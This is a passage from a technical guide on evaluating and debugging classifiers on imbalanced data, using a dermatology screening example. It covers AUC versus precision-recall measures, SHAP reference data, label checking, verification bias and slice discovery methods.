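Textbooks and tutorials often recommend precision-recall curves for imbalanced data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for instance, warns that AUC can be deceptive, because even many false positives give a low false positive rate when there are very many negatives. The screening programme shows that this can happen. But as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, it doesn't follow that average precision is better for choosing between models. They found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall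 curve is the better measure under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues wrote the two areas in a form that shows how they differ:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − p) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen real positive, E is the average over all such choices, FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and p is the prevalence. The second formula divides by the share of all inputs that score above t. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for much more.

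Suppose a model ranks eight photographs from highest to lowest score, and the only two that show disease are second and last. An improved model might move either one up a place, above a healthy photograph. Either change raises AUC from 0.42 to 0.50. Average precision rises from 0.375 to 0.625 if the second photograph moves up, but only to 0.39 if the last one does.

The better measure therefore depends on which errors matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will be used, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. For early cancer screening they recommend AUC, because the patients at risk of being missed have low scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also rejects the claim that AUC overestimates performance under imbalance,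 and notes that precision and recall do not directly use true negatives.

Choosing between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve can also affect some groups of people more than others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted a model's ranking to improve one of the two measures. Improving AUC helped both groups about equally, while improving the precision-recall area mainly helped the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, improving the precision-recall area also worsened the ranking within the lower-prevalence group. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew with the difference in prevalence. A team that selects models by precision-recall area may therefore choose one whose misses are concentrated in the groups where the condition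 is rarest.

### Attributions need a reference group

Many attribution methods also depend on prevalence, because they measure credit against a set of reference examples. SHAP, one of the most widely used, takes the difference between an input's score and the average score of the reference examples, known as background data, and divides it among the input's features. For a model that adds up points, as the clinic's does, the calculation is short:

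credit for a feature = its points × (its value in this photograph − its average value in the background data)

A feature's value is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. One of the clinic's false positives has a ruler but no sign. If the background is a random sample of the clinic's photographs, about 4% of them show the sign and 5.3% show a ruler. The ruler's credit is then 1 × (1 − 0.053), or +0.95, and the sign's is 2 × (0 − 0.04), or −0.08. If instead half of the background photographs show disease, 40% of all the background photographs show the sign and 17% show a ruler. The credits become +0.83 for the ruler and −0.80 for the sign.

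Both explanations are correct, but they use different comparisons. The first compares the photograph with a typical one from the clinic, and the ruler sets it apart. The second compares it with a group in which the sign is common, so the missing sign counts against "disease" almost as much as the ruler counts for it.

For a missed patient with neither cue, the credits are −0.08 and −0.05 with the clinic's own background, but −0.80 and −0.17 with the balanced one. The near-zero credits that identify a miss without a usable cue therefore appear only when the background is mostly healthy. With a balanced background, a tester might mistake the large negative credit for an opposing cue, unless they notice that it belongs to a sign that isn't in the photograph.

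The reference data can even change which cue seems more important. Analysts often rank features by the average size of their credits, ignoring plus and minus signs. For the clinic's model, with the same mix of photographs used as background and as the examples to explain, the averages are:

| Share of diseased photographs | Sign | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.016 | 0.079 |

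At a prevalence of 0.5%, the ruler ranks above the sign. The sign is still worth twice as many points, but it is so rare in the screening programme that it seldom affects anyone's score.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, recommend balancing both the background data and the data to be explained. They studied a network that used 21 measurements, such as age and heart rate, to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. With the original mix of deaths and survivors as background, they marked 14 points that didn't fit the general trend in a plot of the attributions. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and balancing the patients to explain removed two more. The last point belonged to a patient with an unusually high chloride level, and they concluded it was a genuine outlier.

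They also trained new networks on only the highest-ranked measurements. With the top three, AUC was 0.733 for the original ranking and 0.747 for the balanced one. The difference shrank as they added measurements and disappeared at nine. These gains are small, given that the 95% confidence interval for the full network's AUC ran from 0.814 to 0.841.

A ranking that picks out good predictors of death also isn't necessarily the best guide to what the network uses. Balancing could even make shortcuts harder to find. In the clinic, it raises the sign's average credit from 1.5 to 3.4 times the ruler's, which makes the ruler easier to overlook. Calculating the attributions with both backgrounds would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of background.

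### When the model is trained again

The model is the same in all these comparisons. A new model trained on fewer positives may learn a different rule, and an example in a given group can then be evidence of something different.

With very few positives, an irrelevant feature may happen to look like part of the disease. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all examples, whatever their label. The chance that all n positives have it is 2^(−n), and the chance that none has it is the same. The chance that it takes a single value in all the positives is therefore

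2^(−n) + 2^(−n) = 2^(1−n)

If a feature appears at random in half of photographs, the chance that it takes the same value in every positive is 1 in 16 for five positives and 1 in 512 for ten. With only one positive, this is certain. The screening programme has 50 diseased photographs, but only ten of them lack the sign. If photographs had 1,000 independent features of this kind, about two would take the same value in all ten by chance.

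Negatives can keep a model from relying on such a coincidence. About half of the programme's 9,950 healthy photographs would share each of those two features, so neither feature would do much to help a model trained on them tell the classes apart. This doesn't work for a feature that hardly ever occurs in the negatives. Hackstein and Bender mention one such feature, copyright tags like those in the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. The number of positives therefore matters separately from the class ratio, and a larger ratio can even help if it comes from adding negatives.

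One experiment tested the effect of extra negatives using Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The data were selected so that one hospital supplied 90% of the 100 positives and 10% of the negatives. Networks were trained with increasing numbers of negatives and compared by their average accuracy over the four combinations of label and hospital. Accuracy was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, rose at moderate ratios, and dropped again at 30 negatives per positive. Because the link between hospital and label was deliberately built into the data, the experiment can't show that imbalance creates shortcuts, but it does show that discarding negatives to balance a small dataset might strengthen an existing shortcut.

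Hackstein and Bender's remedy uses counterfactual edits, in which an image generator changes a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then labels the edited image, serving as the competent judge who tells shortcuts from look-alikes among false positives. Every edited image is added to the training data with the teacher's label, and the classifier trains further on the enlarged set.

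They compared four ways of training on Camelyon17 and on two sets of celebrity portraits, in which the network had to recognise smiling or male faces. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, with 30 negatives for each positive:

| Data | Positives | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Focal loss | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 74.9 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Smiling | 200 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
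| Male | 100 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Male | 200 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Lymph nodes | 100 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Lymph nodes | 200 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

Balanced batches give the network equal numbers of both classes at each training step, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. The counterfactual method starts from the network trained with balanced batches and improves its scores by 4.7 to 7.1 points with 100 positives, but by no more than 1.4 with 200. This fits the idea that scarce positives make it easier for the network to rely on shortcuts. The results of ordinary training fit it too. Scores rose by 4.9 to 7.7 points when the number of positives increased from 100 to 200, but by only 1.6 to 4.0 when the ratio of negatives to positives fell from 30 to 10 with 100 positives.

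However, the counterfactual method had an advantage in this comparison. Hackstein and Bender replaced the human expert with a teacher classifier they had trained on better data. Its labels for 1,000 edited images gave the method information that the other methods didn't have. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from this information rather than from removing shortcuts.

Imbalance can also mean that few examples contradict a shortcut, even if the classes are the same size. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. When the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, none of 30 two-layer networks solved every test case in which it failed. When it was right for 90%, 23 of 30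 did so at some point in training. In the simplest one-layer networks, the same increase reduced successes from 10 of 30 to none.

Chou and Hoang think the larger networks quickly learned the examples that fitted the shortcut, after which those examples contributed almost nothing to training and the exceptions, which the networks still got wrong, had more influence. This evidence is only correlational and comes from tiny networks on an artificial task. But it suggests that a few training errors can sometimes correct a shortcut, if the network can learn something better.

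Retraining a classifier with a different class balance can change its explanations a great deal. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, trained three types of model to predict lung cancer from British medical records. Each training set held 13,460 patients, but the share with cancer ranged from 50% down to 0.6%. They explained the predictions for the same 100 patients with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input. Then they compared each patient's ten highest-ranked features with those from the model trained on balanced data. When only 0.6% of the training patients had cancer, fewer than 10% of the features in the two lists combined had the same rank in both, for every type of model and both explanation methods.

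The number of cancer patients in these training sets also fell, from 6,730 to 82, so the change may be due to scarce positives rather than to the ratio. In one type of model, predicted risk rose steadily with age after training on balanced data but erratically after training on 82 cancer cases. The model had learned something different, and a good explanation should show that. Rai and colleagues describe the changed rankings as a weakness of the explanation methods, but their results can't show whether the explanations were unreliable or accurately described different models.

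Some disagreement would probably have appeared even without a change in balance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that when two features are strongly correlated, retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance up to half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Methods that account for the cost of errors may add to the instability. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025), models that accounted for what each mistake would cost the lender gave less stable SHAP and LIME explanations than ordinary models did, especially on imbalanced data. Before attributing a changed explanation to a new class balance, a tester should therefore retrain several models at the old balance and see how much their explanations differ.

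## Selecting, checking and explaining examples

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 200 of the clinic's 10,000 photographs and wants to find out which cues the model uses. The order of the work matters, because a wrong label or a shifting threshold can spoil everything that comes after it. A workable order is:

1. Fix the threshold, and use it to sort held-out examples (ones the model did not see in training) into the four outcome groups.
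2. Decide how many examples to read from each group.
3. Select confident errors, errors near the threshold and correct answers that resemble the errors, and add some examples at random.
4. Check the labels of the selected examples.
5. Explain the model's scores for them.
6. Write down a hypothesis about a cue, and what it predicts.
7. Test the prediction by editing new examples.

The examples should be held out because a large network can memorise its training labels, which leaves few training errors to inspect. But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that they often contain the same misleading correlations, so a model that relies on a shortcut still scores well on them.

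Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) measured how large this effect can be in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell online discussion group posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects, because the posts contained headers and author names that were useful clues only within that collection. A second version, trained after people had removed many such features, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

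### Dividing up 200 photographs

One reasonable way to spend the reviewer's time is this:

| Outcome group | Random | Most confident | Nearest the threshold | Matched to an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 30 | 15 | 15 | – | 60 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 | 10 | – | 40 |
| True positives | 30 | – | – | 20 | 50 |
| True negatives | 10 | – | – | 40 | 50 |

The most confident false positives are those with the highest scores, and the most confident false negatives are those with the lowest. A strong cue is easiest to find there. Near the threshold, a slight influence may have decided the answer, so those errors are more likely to involve weak cues, and a small change to the threshold would remove many of them. (The clinic's model gives every false positive one point and every false negative none, so this distinction does not arise for it. Most real classifiers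 give a wide range of scores.)

Matching photographs makes differences easier to see. For each of 40 false positives, the reviewer looks for a true negative taken with the same camera and showing the same body part and skin tone. A ruler that appears in only one of the two photographs then stands out. The reviewer should not match on anything that might be the cue the classifier relies on, because the two photographs would then not differ in it and the comparison would not reveal it.

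Only the random examples can show how common something is in a group, and 30 of them may well miss a fault altogether. If a fault affects a share r of the group, the chance that k random examples are all free of it is

(1 − r)^k ≈ e^(−rk)

If a fault occurs at a low rate r, the chance that none of k random examples shows it is about e^(−rk), which is about 5% when rk = 3. So if none of the k examples shows the fault, its rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. After 30 examples without the fault, the rate could still be about 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300.

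In the clinic, 7% of true positives have a ruler and no sign. A random sample of 30 would contain none of them about 11% of the time. The reviewer could then say only that such cases make up less than a tenth of the group, which is correct but not very reassuring. The rule also assumes that the reviewer would recognise the fault. Someone who has never thought of rulers as a problem could see one and still count the photograph as clean.

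### Labels come first

Suppose that 50 of the 9,500 photographs labelled healthy actually show disease, and that the model treats them like any other diseased photographs. It answers "disease" for 86% of them, or 43. Among the 9,450 people who really are healthy, it gives 378 false alarms:

| Photographs labelled healthy | Really healthy | Really diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers "disease"** | 378 | 43 | 421 |
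| **Model answers "healthy"** | 9,072 | 7 | 9,079 |

Of the 421 apparent false positives, 43 are mislabelled examples that the classifier got right. Only 7 of the 9,079 apparent true negatives are mislabelled, fewer than one in a thousand. The label error rate is about 0.5% across the class, but about 10% among the apparent false positives, which the reviewer most wants to read.

Mislabelling affects the confident errors even more. Of the 43 mislabelled patients, 40 show the sign and score two or three points, while every genuine false positive scores one. All 15 of the "most confident false positives" in the reading plan would therefore be patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. A reviewer who skipped the label check would find attributions centred on diseased skin and might conclude that the model was mistaking a harmless mark for the disease.

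Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that describes this concentration of wrong labels:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of the set that a selection keeps, c is the share of the wrongly labelled examples that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels in the selection. For the clinic's healthy class, π is 0.53%, c is 86% and f is 4.4%, so θ is 10%. The share of wrong labels is much higher in the selection than in the whole set because the model disagrees with most of the wrong labels and few of the right ones.

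Guo measured how often misclassified images have wrong labels, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The label was wrong for 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis misclassified. Only 11% of the images that all 66 misclassified had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and contained nothing that any of the classifiers had named, so this set is not simply the hardest images in the collection.

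Some methods for finding label errors look for examples where a model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied one such method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each example, they took a model's probability for the recorded label and subtracted its highest probability for any other label. They estimated from the model's probabilities how many examples to flag, then flagged those with the lowest results. Five people then examined each flagged example, except in the two largest test sets, where only a sample was checked. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

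On average, people confirmed 51% of the flagged examples, which implies that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the unflagged examples. People disagreed about the right label for many of the confirmed errors. Of the 725 errors confirmed in IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, 552 had no majority for any answer, and the other 173 had a clear majority for the opposite label.

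Correcting labels can change an error group almost beyond recognition. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled a test in which models answer questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" Two people agreed on each new label, and the team dropped questions with no clear answer. Of the questions whose recorded answer was "yes", 9.3% should have had "no", for instance because a scooter had been taken for a motorcycle, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In the version where the absent objects are chosen at random, these are the counts for one vision-language model, InternVL2.5-26B:

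| Labels | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,402 | 60 | 98 | 1,440 |
| Corrected | 1,150 | 111 | 9 | 1,504 |

Nearly all of the original 98 apparent misses disappeared. Someone studying them to learn why the model overlooked objects would mostly have been examining cases where the object was absent or debatable. The number of false positives almost doubled, because some answers that had counted as true positives named objects that were not there.

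A reviewer should therefore also check the labels of answers counted as correct. Correcting labels only among the errors can turn apparent mistakes into correct answers but never the reverse, so it overstates the model's performance. If the clinic corrected only the 43 apparent false positives, measured recall would rise from 86% to 87%, although true recall would still be 86% (473 of 550 patients). Answers counted as correct can also include many wrong labels when a model has learned the same mistake as the people who wrote the labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and gave the corrected labels less often.

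The checker should judge each photograph without seeing the recorded label or the model's answer, since either could influence the decision. The new label can still be wrong. The two relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of images, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors. Putting disputed examples in a third category keeps them from distorting either error group.

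Attribution heat maps are a poor substitute for this check, because a plausible map is no evidence that the label is right. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after reversing 10% of the training labels. They then compared the heat maps for a mislabelled training image with those from a network trained on the same image with its correct label. The maps looked much alike for every method tested, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99 out of 1.

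### When people check only the alarms

Once a model is in daily use, many organisations check only its positive predictions. *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications* (Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice in industry, where each positive prediction raises an alarm that a human analyst verifies. The researchers worked with a bank that uses such a system to look for fraud.

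If the clinic's doctors examined only the 810 people with positive answers, they would find 430 patients and 380 false alarms. They could calculate precision but not recall, because the 70 patients with negative answers would remain unidentified among 9,120 healthy people. Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias.

The damage is worse if the clinic records everyone without an alarm as healthy. Recall then appears to be 100%, because the model flagged everyone who is recorded as ill. The 70 missed patients are wrongly labelled healthy, and a later search through the model's mistakes can't find them because its predictions match those labels. If the clinic retrains the model on these records, it also trains the model to classify these 70 people as healthy.

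The remedy is to examine a random sample of people without an alarm. A tenth of the clinic's 9,190 negative answers is 919 people, of whom about seven would be missed patients. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 70 misses and a recall of 86%. Because seven is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 28 to 144 misses, or from 94% down to 75% recall. A smaller sample could easily mislead, because a sample of 300 people would have about a one in ten chance of including no missed patients. By the rule of three, the miss rate would then be below 1%, which still allows for up to about 92 missed patients among the 9,190.

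If the scores vary, the clinic can save effort by examining more people with scores just below the threshold and fewer with low scores. It must then weight the results, counting a miss as two if doctors examined one in two people in that group, and as fifty if they examined one in fifty. The clinic can't leave out the low-scoring group, because it may contain misses caused by a missing or opposing cue.

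Collections for testing search engines have a similar gap, since a document that nobody has linked to a query usually counts as irrelevant. In *MRMR* (2025), one such collection, people checked 120 documents that the best search model had ranked highly on knowledge questions and found that 2.5% were relevant but labelled irrelevant. Checking highly ranked documents is a good way to find missing labels, but it does not show how many relevant documents are ranked lower.

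### Explanations beside outcome counts

Once the labels are reliable, explanations can show which examples the model treats alike. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes combining explanations with outcome counts during a year's work with NYU Langone Medical Center. Its emergency department wanted to know early which patients it would admit, because preparing a hospital bed takes about two hours, during which the patient occupies a place someone else could use. Medication orders were the earliest useful information on record, so the team trained models to predict admission from those alone.

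The first dataset covered 5,980 patients and 398 medications, and 28% of the patients were admitted. The team focused on a small neural network with an AUC of 0.80 on test patients. They chose the threshold that produced the fewest errors on the training data.

To explain an answer, they adapted the method of Martens and Provost. Their program removed medications from a patient's record one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changed the score most, until the answer changed. It then restored any medication that hadn't been needed. In symbols, for a record v with the answer L(v), the program looked for a small set e such that

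L(v − e) ≠ L(v)

and this set was the explanation. The program could not add medications, because an unrelated drug with a strong effect could have drowned out the rest of the record. If no removal changed the answer, it gave the whole record as the explanation.

This method works only for records made of many yes-or-no features, most of them absent, and the explanations can be long. Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations*, applied a similar method to 4,356 online reviews of doctors. Explanations of up to five words covered only 64% of the reviews.

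For the hospital, the team put all patients with the same explanation into one row and displayed the row's true and false positives and negatives. The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip. Another frequent one was diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium that patients receive before a scan. The paper prints the larger counts and the totals, and the rest follow by subtraction:

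| Explanation | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | 6 | 7 | 93 | 207 | 99 of 313 |
| Diatrizoate meglumine | 19 | 26 | 12 | 46 | 31 of 103 |

In the group given a sodium chloride drip, the network predicted admission for only 6 of the 99 patients who were admitted. The team inspected individual records and saw that it predicted admission when patients received the drip with certain other drugs, and discharge when the drip was their only medication. From a drip alone, a doctor can infer little more than that the patient needed fluid. About 32% of the group were admitted, compared with 27% of all test patients, so knowing that a patient had the drip barely helped to predict admission. Most of the 93 false negatives had records similar to those of the 207 true negatives, and even a better network trained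 on the same data could not have distinguished patients with identical records.

"Sodium chloride" may not be the cause of many of these answers. When it is the only drug on the record, removing it leaves an empty record. If the network also predicts discharge for an empty record, the answer doesn't change, and the program lists sodium chloride only because there is nothing else to list. As with other default answers, the explanation then lists what the record contains rather than what affected the score.

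The contrast medium was also uninformative, because it showed that a doctor had ordered a scan but not what the scan had found. Krause and colleagues concluded that the hospital needed better data and collected a second dataset of 154,580 patients that also included final diagnoses.

At first, results were worse with the new data. Without the diagnoses, the best AUC on test patients was only 0.68. A chart of the scores showed a huge number of patients at a single value. The explanations revealed that this was because 62,776 of the 123,664 test patients had no recorded medication. The network predicted that all of them would go home, but 11,394 were admitted. These false negatives made up nearly half of all admitted test patients. The team suspected a recording error because so many records were empty. The first dataset had contained no patients without medication, and when the team left them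 out of the second one too, the test AUC returned to 0.80. Counting the empty records would also have found the problem, but aggregate measures had shown only that something was wrong.

Adding the diagnoses raised the test AUC to 0.88, and nearly all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses. Predictions for some groups were almost perfect, and 114 of the 115 patients whose explanation was "sepsis" were admitted. But doctors make the final diagnosis at about the time they decide whether to admit a patient, so the diagnosis leaked the label into the input, and a prediction that depends on it comes too late to prepare a bed. The largest group, with 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "unspecified", and 80% of them were admitted. The team traced this to an old hospital policy that let doctors omit the diagnosis for patients they admitted.

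Someone who read only the errors would probably have missed the leak, because it led to correct predictions. The team judged the medication-only model more useful in practice despite its lower AUC. The case study can't show how much the explanations contributed, because it had no comparison group working without explanations and much of the insight came from a doctor who knew what the drugs were for.

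Explanations also differ in how well they separate the outcome groups. On public income data, Arslan and colleagues found that grouping examples automatically by their SHAP values matched the split between true and false positives slightly better than grouping them by the original data (0.084 against 0.004, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). On their partner bank's fraud data, the SHAP groups did no better than chance.

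### Testing the suspicion on new cases

By this stage the clinic's reviewer suspects that the model relies on the ruler, but has probably also noticed hair, ink, lighting and many other things. If the reviewer compares two groups on 30 properties that the model ignores, and each has a 5% chance of looking different by accident, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. The photographs that suggested a hypothesis are therefore a poor test of it.

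The reviewer should write down a prediction before looking at any more photographs. If a ruler alone is enough to make the classifier answer "disease", pasting one into a photograph of healthy skin should change the answer to "disease". The reviewer draws 60 new true negatives at random and pastes a ruler into each, and all 60 answers change. By the rule of three, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that a ruler would fail to change the answer in fewer than 5% of such photographs.

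The reviewer should also make a control edit, because covering part of a picture can affect the score whatever is pasted there. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) gives an example from a network that distinguishes dog breeds, where explanations suggested that people standing beside a dog affected the "Siberian husky" score. Pasting a person into 60 dog photographs lowered the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265, while pasting in a blank patch lowered it to 0.342. Nearly a third of the drop might have come from covering part of the picture, but most of it seems to have come from the person. In the clinic, the control would be a blank strip of card the size of a ruler.

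New photographs from the same clinic can show that the model uses the ruler. To estimate how often the model would fail elsewhere, the reviewer needs labelled photographs from other clinics, because the failure rate depends on how those clinics use rulers. Labelled web pages similarly exposed the failures of the classifier of religious messages.

### Do explanations help people find the cue?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier for wolves and huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier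 and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students saw the explanations on their second look at the same photographs, and no group took a second look without them. Some of the 13 who newly mentioned the background might have noticed it anyway. Twelve students had already suspected it from the photographs and answers alone, but the researchers had made the comparison unusually easy by choosing two errors that broke the link between animal and snow.

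Reading a classifier's errors doesn't always reveal problems in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study of the discussion-group messages in which people looked at many mistakes without noticing the serious problems. In their own experiment with those messages, most people who saw explanations from the two classifiers side by side picked the one that did better on the web pages, even though it was less accurate on the held-out messages.

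Adebayo and colleagues asked for a decision instead of a description. Their 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three ways of making the heat maps:

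| Heat map | Normal model | Model relying on backgrounds | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median was the same for the normal model and the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because of its predictions. Judging a model by its predictions does little to reveal a shortcut that usually gives the right answer.

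The heat maps were not obviously at fault. In a separate test, the team placed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The resulting network identified the background with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, and the heat maps highlighted the background. The difficult step was using a correct heat map to make a decision about the model. The husky study made this step easier by asking its participants, who were all trained in machine learning, how the classifier worked.

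*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) also found that explanations can improve people's understanding of a model much more than their awareness that something is wrong with it. The experiment tested charts that explain biased models. Some charts stated the model's output and the strength and direction of each feature's influence, while others left readers to work these out. The explicit charts improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, but raised people's perception of bias by only 0.22 and lowered their trust by 0.26. All three effects were statistically significant.

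Poor explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which some participants received uninformative explanations, to check whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. These participants were worse at predicting a classifier's answers than people who received no explanation.

The simplest alternative is to show people inputs next to the model's answers. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* compared this with more elaborate explanations in a study of 240 people, using artificial images in which the researchers knew which attributes mattered to the model. Participants who compared images and predictions identified those attributes better than participants who received concept-based explanations. The clinic's reviewer could therefore start with the matched photographs and the model's answers, and write down any suspected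 cues before opening a heat map. Any cue the reviewer notices only after seeing the heat map needs the same test on new photographs as the cues noticed without it.

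## Splitting an error group into causes and repairing them

An error group may contain mistakes with several causes, so confirming one cue doesn't explain the whole group. For example, of the clinic's 100 misses at a threshold of 1.5, 70 patients have neither cue and score zero, and 30 have only a ruler and score one, so the average score of 0.3 matches none of them.

A group of false positives can also have more than one cause. Suppose another version of the model gives a point for an ink mark as well as for a ruler. Half of its false positives have a ruler in the upper-right corner, and the other half have ink in the lower left. Averaging their heat maps would give two faint spots. A reader might conclude that the model needs both a ruler and ink, although none of the photographs contains both.

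A slice is a set of examples that share a describable property and on which the model does unusually badly. The collapsed lungs without a chest drain were a slice that a radiologist found by eye. Slice discovery methods search for slices automatically.

### Grouping errors that look alike

Most of these methods start with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image, and similar images get similar lists. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, also computes embeddings for phrases, so a program can find the phrase whose embedding is closest to those of a group of images.

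Clustering embeddings alone would sort photographs by content, whether or not the model classified them correctly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore added each example's label and the model's answer. They assume that every example belongs to one slice, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of answers. Their program looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

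Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here P(j) is the share of examples in slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. A larger γ gives labels and answers more weight relative to appearance, and the team set γ to 10. The program fits 25 slices and reports those in which the mix of answers differs most from the mix of labels.

Domino tends to keep false positives and false negatives apart, partly because almost all the examples in a slice come from one cell of the confusion matrix when fitting starts. When the team started from embeddings alone, they got slices that mixed false positives with true positives. Domino also would not report a slice made up of equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, because it would have as many positive predictions as positive labels.

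An older method, Spotlight, searches for regions of the embedding space with a high loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Loss doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. If a model gives a healthy photograph a 90% probability of disease and a diseased one a 10% probability, the loss is the same for both: −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, also use only the embeddings and the loss. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and give it a weight w between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise

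Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

The loss on example i is lᵢ, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is one of example i's nearest neighbours and 0 if not. The first sum favours examples with high loss, the second favours examples with many links to each other, and λ sets the balance between them. The total weight can't exceed a fixed share of the data, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. The method also works for tasks without positive and negative answers, but its slices can mix false positives with false negatives. Running it on each true class separately would prevent this.

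In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) treat each true class separately. Within each class, they fit a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the flat boundary best separating two sets of points. It separates the embeddings of examples the model classified correctly from those of examples it got wrong. In the clinic, one boundary would separate true positives from false negatives, and another would separate true negatives from false positives. The direction perpendicular to each boundary runs from easy examples to hard ones, and the team looks for captions whose embeddings point the same way.

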